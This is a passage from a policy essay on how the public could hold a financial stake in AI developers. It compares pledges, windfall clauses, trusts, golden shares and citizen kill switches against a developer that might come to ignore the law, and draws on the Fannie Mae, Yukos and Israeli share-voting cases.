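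The bill also tries to address the profit motive. Schneier and his co-author point out that public pension funds rarely use their shares for the public interest, because their managers have a legal duty to make money. The bill would free the fund's directors from that duty, so they could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without the risk of being sued for it. This answers the legal part of the objection, but the commissioners would still know that a lower share price meant smaller cheques.

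Avi-Yonah thinks that if a half-public company did serious harm, voters would blame the government for not stopping it. He gives this as a reason politicians might refuse the shares, but it would also give a government that had accepted them a reason to be careful.

If the fund owned half of every leading developer, it could vote for all of them to slow down together when a race became dangerous. That may be its most valuable power, yet the bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in any way that coordinates the conduct of competitors. The ban makes sense against price-fixing, but as written it also seems to cover a joint delay for safety. The commission could still ask one developer to wait, though the others would then overtake it.

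Avi-Yonah prefers a "golden share", which gives the government a veto over certain decisions. Britain used such shares when it privatised its utilities, and the US government holds one in US Steel. A golden share can provide control without a large financial stake, so an official could use it to stop a release without losing a dividend. A separate fund without votes could then hold the public's financial stake, preferably one the government does not own. This split would remove the conflict of interest within any one office, though the president would still answer to voters who received the payments.

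## Which claims would survive a dominant developer?

A golden share, a trust and a class vote all depend on someone who can make the developer obey. Suppose a trustee owns 5 percent of an AI developer on the public's behalf, and the directors delete those shares from the company's register. The outcome depends on how powerful the developer has become.

- If it is immensely rich but obeys the courts, the trustee sues, a judge orders the company to restore the shares, and the company does so.
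- If it can shape legislation, regulators and appointments, a new law might let it buy out the trustee for a trivial sum before the trial. Everyone still obeys the courts, but the courts have a worse law to apply.
- If it can ignore the law, or controls the state, the trustee wins and nothing changes, or no judge will hear the case.

A developer could be in different positions in different countries, for instance by obeying English courts while writing its own rules at home.

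The table shows how each instrument would fare in all three situations. The last row covers a device that would let citizens shut down equipment they own. The idea comes from *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay by Trammell and Ho (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends.

| Instrument | The developer obeys courts | It shapes laws, regulators and appointments | It ignores the law or controls the state |
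|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Fails if the board chooses not to pay | Fails the same way | Fails the same way |
| Windfall clause in a binding contract | Mostly holds, but the company can delay in court or move assets out before the profits arrive | A new law caps the debt, or a friendly regulator accepts accounts that show no windfall | The company ignores the judgment |
| Warrant or other contingent security | Holds if well drafted; otherwise a share split, spin-off or early buyout can make it worthless | A new law lets the company cancel it cheaply before it has paid anything | The company refuses to issue the shares |
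| Escrowed shares | Hold if the release date is fixed; otherwise the company disputes the condition | A law or a regulator postpones the release | The company never registers the new owner |
| Shares in an irrevocable trust | Hold, though a small stake may still earn nothing | A law weakens the trustee's vetoes, or a regulator sends the profits elsewhere | The company stops paying dividends or deletes the trustee from its register |
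| Shares held by citizens | Hold, but many owners sell and few sue | A regulator sends the profits elsewhere, unless enough voters object | The company stops paying dividends or deletes the owners from its register |
| Shares held by a government fund | Hold against the company | The legislature repeals the fund or spends it | Whoever controls the state controls the shares |
| Golden share | Holds, but brings in no money | The official who holds it never uses it | The company ignores the veto |
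| Other assets, bought by selling some of the shares and kept in several countries | Hold | Mostly hold, though a law could order trustees at home to bring the money back | Hold where foreign governments protect them |
| Equipment that citizens can switch off | Holds, and citizens hardly need the switches | A law orders the removal of the switches | Works until the developer disables the switches or builds new equipment |

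Careful drafting prevents most of these failures if the developer obeys courts. If the developer ignores court orders, no claim recorded in its own books is safe, and the public keeps only the assets that have already left the company. The case between these two is the hardest to plan for, because the public can lose nearly everything without anyone breaking the law.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

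Something close to that happened to the private shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two federally chartered companies that buy and guarantee American home loans. In September 2008, during the housing crisis, a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, took control of both companies. The Treasury promised them capital and received senior preferred shares, which paid a 10 percent annual dividend on the money the companies drew.

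The companies were soon drawing money from the Treasury to pay the Treasury its dividend. In August 2012, the agency and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with a quarterly one equal to the companies' entire net worth above a set reserve. According to the appeals court opinion in FindLaw's *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*, the companies paid the Treasury $130 billion in 2013, when the old terms would have required $19 billion, and by the end of 2022 they had paid $151.2 billion more than under the old terms. Private shareholders kept their shares but could no longer expect a dividend.

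Most of their lawsuits failed because the 2008 law that created the agency also barred courts from restraining its work as "conservator", the legal role in which it ran the companies. In June 2021 the Supreme Court decided that the agency had stayed within its authority, so the bar applied, according to SCOTUSblog's *Collins v. Yellen*. The same decision struck down limits on the president's power to remove the agency's director, which gave the president more control over the agency.

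Another appeals court rejected the argument that the government had taken the shareholders' property without compensation. Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025) explains that Congress had let the agency put the public's interests ahead of the shareholders', so the companies had no property interest to support the shareholders' claim. This weakens one of the main reasons for giving AI shares to citizens or a private trust instead of a government fund. The Fifth Amendment would protect those owners if Congress seized their shares outright, but it may not protect them if Congress has authorised a regulator to run the developer and redirect its profits.

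One claim did succeed. Under American contract law, a shareholder's agreement includes an implied promise not to act arbitrarily or unreasonably in a way that defeats the shareholder's reasonable expectations. The first jury could not agree on whether the agency had broken this promise, but in 2023 a second jury found that it had and awarded $612.4 million, which interest raised to $812 million. The appeals court upheld the award in July 2026 but refused to let some of the shareholders seek $48 billion in restitution. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026) reports that the judges thought restitution would interfere with the agency's powers as conservator.

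The $812 million is about half of 1 percent of the extra $151.2 billion the Treasury received. That comparison overstates the shareholders' losses, because they would never have received all of that money, and the companies might have collapsed without the Treasury's capital.

The court's measure of damages is more worrying for a public stake in AI. The trial judge let shareholders claim only the value their shares lost when the possibility of dividends disappeared, not the dividends they would eventually have received. As evidence of that loss, the shareholders cited a fall of about $1.6 billion on the day of the announcement. The super-junior shares described earlier pay nothing until other shareholders have received $10 trillion. If investors value them at $1 billion today and a regulator redirects the profits tomorrow, damages calculated this way could not exceed $1 billion, even if the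 shares would later have paid $2 trillion.

In this case the stronger party was a government in a financial emergency. A developer that wanted the same result would need a law giving a regulator emergency powers over AI companies, a regulator willing to use them, and an agreement that sent the profits to someone the developer favoured. Lawmakers might pass such a law for good safety reasons, years before anyone thought of using it this way. They could reduce the risk by stating in the law that any emergency order must leave the public's share of profits unchanged.

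### Yukos

The former owners of the oil company Yukos have had far more success in court but have still collected almost nothing. Yukos was Russia's largest private oil producer, and its main shareholder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, criticised the Kremlin. Between 2003 and 2006, according to *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025) by OSW, a Warsaw research institute, the government fined the company billions of dollars for alleged unpaid taxes and drove it into bankruptcy. The state oil company Rosneft ended up with Yukos's main production unit, which was auctioned at a discount of more than 60 percent. Khodorkovsky was sentenced to ten years in prison.

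The government did not need to cancel anyone's shares. The shareholders still owned Yukos, but Yukos no longer owned the oil.

In 2014 an international tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to three companies that had held most of Yukos's shares. Russia appealed for 11 years, until the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the award in October 2025. With interest, it now exceeds $65 billion. In March 2026, London's High Court ruled that the shareholders could pursue Russian state assets in Britain too. By then they had recovered only about $1.9 million, mostly from the sale of vodka trademarks (The Moscow Times, *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets*, 2026), or about three cents for every $1,000 they are owed.

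A creditor who wins abroad must find assets to seize and then persuade a court to allow their sale. OSW reports that in 2017 a Belgian court cancelled an earlier seizure of Russian property and bank accounts after the Russian authorities intervened. In the United States, the shareholders' case could resume in December 2025, but Michelman & Robinson's *D.C. Circuit Clears Way for $50 Billion Yukos Enforcement to Resume* notes that the courts still had to decide whether Russia was immune. England's Court of Appeal ordered Russia to put up nearly £1 million in security during an appeal, citing a "real risk" that Russia would not pay if it lost (Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*).

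Prime's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026) reported in October that two of the three companies have asked Belgian courts for access to Russian assets at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. These assets would cover far more of the debt than trademarks could. But OSW notes that central banks' property has special legal protection, and that Western governments froze Russia's reserves by a political decision, not a judicial one.

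Yukos also shows that great wealth doesn't always put a company above the state. The Russian government destroyed Yukos, the country's largest private oil producer, within about three years. A public fund that owned 5 percent of the company would have lost its stake in the fight between the government and Khodorkovsky. A public shareholder in an AI developer could likewise lose if the government attacked the developer, even if the attack was meant to protect the public.

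### Holders, assets and courts in several countries

A developer that ignored one country's courts might still have to obey those of others. The Yukos shareholders at least obtained an award, because the Energy Charter Treaty lets foreign investors in energy take a state to arbitration. Such treaties generally do not protect a country's own citizens. Spreading a public stake among holders in many countries could therefore give some of them a legal route that local holders lack, if a treaty covers AI companies. The foreign holders' governments might also object on their behalf.

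Foreign courts could be more useful against a company than they have been against Russia, because a private company has no sovereign immunity. Suppose a developer stops obeying American courts, owes a public trust $100 billion, and owns data centres in England worth $20 billion. If the original contract gave English courts jurisdiction, they could order the sale of the data centres. The trust would recover at most $20 billion that way, though the developer might pay more to keep its English customers. The choice of court therefore matters less than the value of the assets that court can seize.

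In November 2026, creditors were using Finnish bailiffs to pursue three awards worth more than €25 billion in total against Russia and the gas company Gazprom, according to Kommersant's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026). One of them, Yukos Capital, claims €4.3 billion, separately from the main shareholders' award. The Ukrainian energy company Naftogaz, which claims €4.9 billion, had frozen property worth just over €35 million, mostly real estate. The Finnish broadcaster Yle expects the creditors to miss out on most of the money because Russia has too few assets in Finland.

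Moving the public's own assets abroad gives more protection, because the public then has nothing to collect from the developer. Suppose a trust that keeps all its money in one country has a 20 percent chance of losing it all over 30 years. If it spreads the money equally across ten countries with the same risk, its expected loss is still 20 percent. But if the risks are independent, the chance of losing more than half drops from 20 percent to about 0.6 percent. The risks would be less independent if one developer supplied all ten countries with the AI their economies needed.

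Assets abroad also depend on the host government's goodwill. In 2022, for example, G7 countries froze the Russian central bank's reserves. And to buy other assets, the trust has to sell some of its shares in the developer. If it sold 2 percent of its remaining shares each year for 20 years, it would keep about two thirds of them and have the proceeds from the rest invested elsewhere. Selling that much seems reasonable for a fund that takes the risk of a lawless developer seriously, but excessive for one that cares only about the windfall.

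### Would property outlast paid work?

All these protections depend on governments continuing to respect property owned by people whose work they no longer need. Trammell and Ho describe the case for doubting that they will. Democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution, when factories needed educated workers, who lived close together and could strike. If robots do all the work, people lose the power to strike, and governments may have less reason to listen to them.

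Trammell and Ho think this argument may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already make large transfers to people whose work they value little, including elderly, disabled and destitute people. The two suggest that these transfers can continue for the same reason that rich citizens pay tax today. Each citizen expects that if they cheat, a legal system funded by the others' taxes will force them to pay. But Trammell and Ho accept that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could upset this balance.

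Support for elderly people is weaker evidence for lasting transfers than it seems, because elderly people vote and most workers expect to become old. Support for people with lifelong disabilities is a closer parallel, though workers who might become disabled, or who have disabled relatives, have reason to pay for that too. Neither example comes from a society in which almost no voter works, because none has existed yet.

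In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Assadi makes a bolder case for property. He argues that AI systems with property rights would not kill people or steal from them, because doing so would undermine a property system that was extremely valuable to the AIs.

This argument implies that a small public stake is safer than a large one. Suppose a powerful group owns 95 percent of all wealth and could seize the 5 percent that ordinary people own. If the seizure made other owners feel free to seize things too, and this created a more than 5 percent chance that the group would later lose everything, the group would be worse off on average. If ordinary people owned half of all wealth, seizing it would leave the group better off on average unless the added risk exceeded 50 percent.

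The argument fails if the powerful can take from one kind of owner without alarming the rest. British settlers in Tasmania, whom the podcast also discusses, took Aboriginal people's land and went on respecting each other's property. Investors also seem able to treat a seizure as an exception. Treisman's figures show a huge rise in Russian share prices between 1998 and 2008, a period that includes the years when the government dismantled Yukos. Prices might have risen further without the Yukos affair, but it did not destroy the market.

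The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money will still matter once AI can do all work, but that such AI gives society less incentive to care about people and makes those who already hold power more effective and harder to dislodge. Factories and data centres could then keep their value, and their main owners could keep control, while small shareholders, including the public with its 5 percent, lost out.

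Under more radical forecasts, property might not mean anything. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit criticises economists for changing the parameters of their models while assuming that nothing fundamental will change. Expecting a share to still pay dividends 50 years after full automation seems to make that assumption. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a future in which benevolent superintelligent AIs level out inequalities themselves. The public would then not need shares, but the essay is not optimistic about this outcome, because AI companies would have to tell their systems to follow the systems' own moral judgment.

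A reader who commented on another essay, *On Owning Galaxies*, thinks there is a strong possibility that AI systems will instead follow the written specifications that companies give them, as they do now. The commenter accepts that property rights may not survive but defends considering their survival as one scenario among many. In that scenario, if AI systems also run the banks, the courts and the police, the public's shares are only as safe as the specifications make them. A developer could promise in advance that its models will never help anyone cancel the public's shares unlawfully. But the public would still be relying on the company's word unless outsiders could check the models and stop the company from retraining them.

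Under some of these forecasts, the choice between a profit pledge and shares is irrelevant. Both are worthless if AIs abolish property and unnecessary if AIs share everything equally. The choice matters in futures where property survives in some form, so a developer can reasonably plan for those without knowing how likely they are.

### From philanthropy to off switches

Trammell and Ho rank the main schemes for sharing wealth by how much control citizens get over the capital that produces it. From least control to most, the schemes are:

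- philanthropy, in which the owners of the machines decide whether to give anything
- a universal basic income, under which citizens influence capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate it
- a sovereign wealth fund, through which the state can also vote as a shareholder
- universal basic capital, under which citizens own shares, vote them and collect the dividends themselves
- universal basic capital with "kill switches", which would let each citizen direct, shut down or even destroy some physical equipment.

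Trammell and Ho also note that a democratic fund that uses its votes aggressively might give citizens more real influence than millions of individually held shares. A profit pledge is close to philanthropy on this scale, while a windfall clause gives the public's representative a right to sue but no control over capital.

Shares have another advantage over taxes in this ranking because a state can tax a company only where it has jurisdiction, while a shareholder is entitled to dividends wherever the company moves. A developer that left the United States might escape American taxes but would still owe the same dividend on every share. The advantage disappears if the company stops paying dividends or moves its profits to a company the public does not own.

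Trammell and Ho admit that kill switches might sound "cartoonish", and that badly designed ones would put critical infrastructure at immense risk. They include the idea to show how far control could go. A kill switch would work like a strike. Suppose a developer earns $2 trillion a year from data centres that citizens can shut down, and it withholds $500 billion a year from those citizens. A three-month shutdown would cost the developer $500 billion, as much as it saves by withholding the money for a year, so it would do better to pay if it believed the threat.

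The threat to shut down the data centres would be hard to believe if hospitals and food deliveries depended on them too, because a shutdown would also hurt the citizens. Citizens would have to act together, since the developer would hardly notice the loss of one person's few chips. A trustee who controlled all the switches could solve that problem, but the developer would then need to influence only the trustee. Hackers and hostile governments would also have an obvious target. Someone would have to install the switches while the developer still needed the public's permission to build, because after that it could build its next data centre without them.

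A less drastic option is to leave some capital outside the developer's control from the start. For example, if a public body owned and ran its own data centre, a developer that broke its promises could not turn it off. But the public body would have to keep replacing the chips, and it could run the best models only if it had copies of them.

Governments could also give people money and let them buy as much control as they wanted. Trammell and Ho argue that this might not be enough, because people used to living on wages may save too little, and buying control individually may cost far more than buying it together. They add that wide ownership may also protect everyone else, since a few people with self-replicating drones and most of the capital could dominate the rest. Someone who buys shares for the income has little reason to consider that benefit to others.

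### Do shareholders defend their shares?

Physical control might be unnecessary if ownership gave enough voters a reason to defend their stake. Huang and Manning hope for something like this, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a "property-owning democracy", in which capital is owned widely enough that people have roughly equal political influence. They think citizens with a stake in AI would gain political power as AI's share of the economy grew, and could use that power to keep their stake.

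Experience is mixed on whether having many holders protects a claim. Russia's voucher programme survived a change of government partly because so many people already held vouchers, but Alaska's legislators cut the yearly dividend even though almost every voter receives it.

The best experiment on whether assets change votes is reported in *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo 2018). Before the March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo randomly chose 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to be offered financial assets and kept the other 309 as a control group. The assets were Israeli or Palestinian shares, or vouchers to buy shares, worth about $50 or $100. Recipients traded for up to seven weeks and could buy or sell up to 10 percent of their holdings each week. Anyone who made no decision lost the 10 percent they could have traded. The researchers set the limit partly because they believed inexperienced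 Russians had sold their privatisation shares too quickly.

The main division in Israeli politics is over the conflict with the Palestinians. The left wanted to restart peace talks, while the right was sceptical of them.

| Vote in 2015 | Control group | Change among people assigned assets |
|---|---|---|
| Parties of the right | 36% | Down 4 to 5 percentage points |
| Likud, the governing party of the right | 20% | Down 4 to 5 percentage points |
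| Parties of the left | 25% | Up 4 to 6 percentage points |

These are large effects for such small sums. The $50 portfolios worked almost as well as the $100 ones, and the effect on voting intentions was still visible a year later. Participants were also unlikely to have tailored their answers to please the researchers. Jha and Shayo asked about politics and investments in separate anonymous surveys, and only one participant mentioned elections when asked what the investment study could show.

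The size of the effects is less certain. In a control group of 309 people, a change of 4 to 5 points is about 14 votes. Jha and Shayo also deliberately included extra centrist swing voters, who may change their minds more easily than most people.

About a third of the people assigned assets in the experiment had to cash out before the election. The effect was at least as strong among them, although they no longer held the assets, so the experiment does not show that people vote to protect their shares. Jha and Shayo think that following the market taught people about the economic risks of conflict and made them more willing to accept concessions for peace. If so, AI shares might make citizens pay more attention to the AI industry, but what they learn could lead them to support the developer or oppose it.

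The effect may also depend on how people hold their shares. The Israelis checked prices and made a choice every week. Citizens whose shares sat in a trust they never thought about would learn much less. The individual accounts described earlier, with votes held by a trustee, might preserve some of this learning if people could see what they owned and how the trustee had voted. The stake would not have to be large, since the $100 per adult calculated earlier for a 5 percent stake matches the larger portfolios in the experiment.

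Jha's earlier historical work is closer to the case of a dominant developer. He studied whether English politicians who could buy shares in overseas companies became more likely to support Parliament's supremacy over the king. Jha and Shayo count England, the United States and Japan as countries where new financial assets appear to have reduced conflict after a revolution. But the English politicians already sat in Parliament, so owning shares may have given them a reason to use power they already had. Most citizens facing a dominant developer would need to gain power first.

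### Owners who stop objecting

The opposite worry is that a regular payment from an AI company would make people less willing to criticise it. Huang and Manning fear that citizens who live on benefits paid for by AI would become "passive recipients or clients". They argue this without giving evidence, and they are writing about benefits, not shares.

A small shareholding gives people little financial reason to stay silent. Suppose a developer lobbies for a law that would transfer $100 billion from the public to itself. If the public owns 5 percent of the developer, it gets back at most $5 billion and is at least $95 billion worse off. With a 50 percent stake, it gets back up to half, which could weaken public opposition considerably, especially if people notice their dividend more than the harm. People who depend on the dividend for food and rent may also fear any change that could interrupt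 it, even one that would benefit them in the long run.

A developer has much more influence over people when it can withhold payments from them individually. An ordinary dividend goes to every share of the same class, so a developer cannot legally cut off one critic without cutting off everyone else who holds that class. A charity that hopes for another grant from a company's fund has a stronger reason to avoid criticizing the company. Anthropic's planned fund could create this problem if it makes large donations to chosen nonprofits. A fixed rule that paid everyone the same amount would avoid it.
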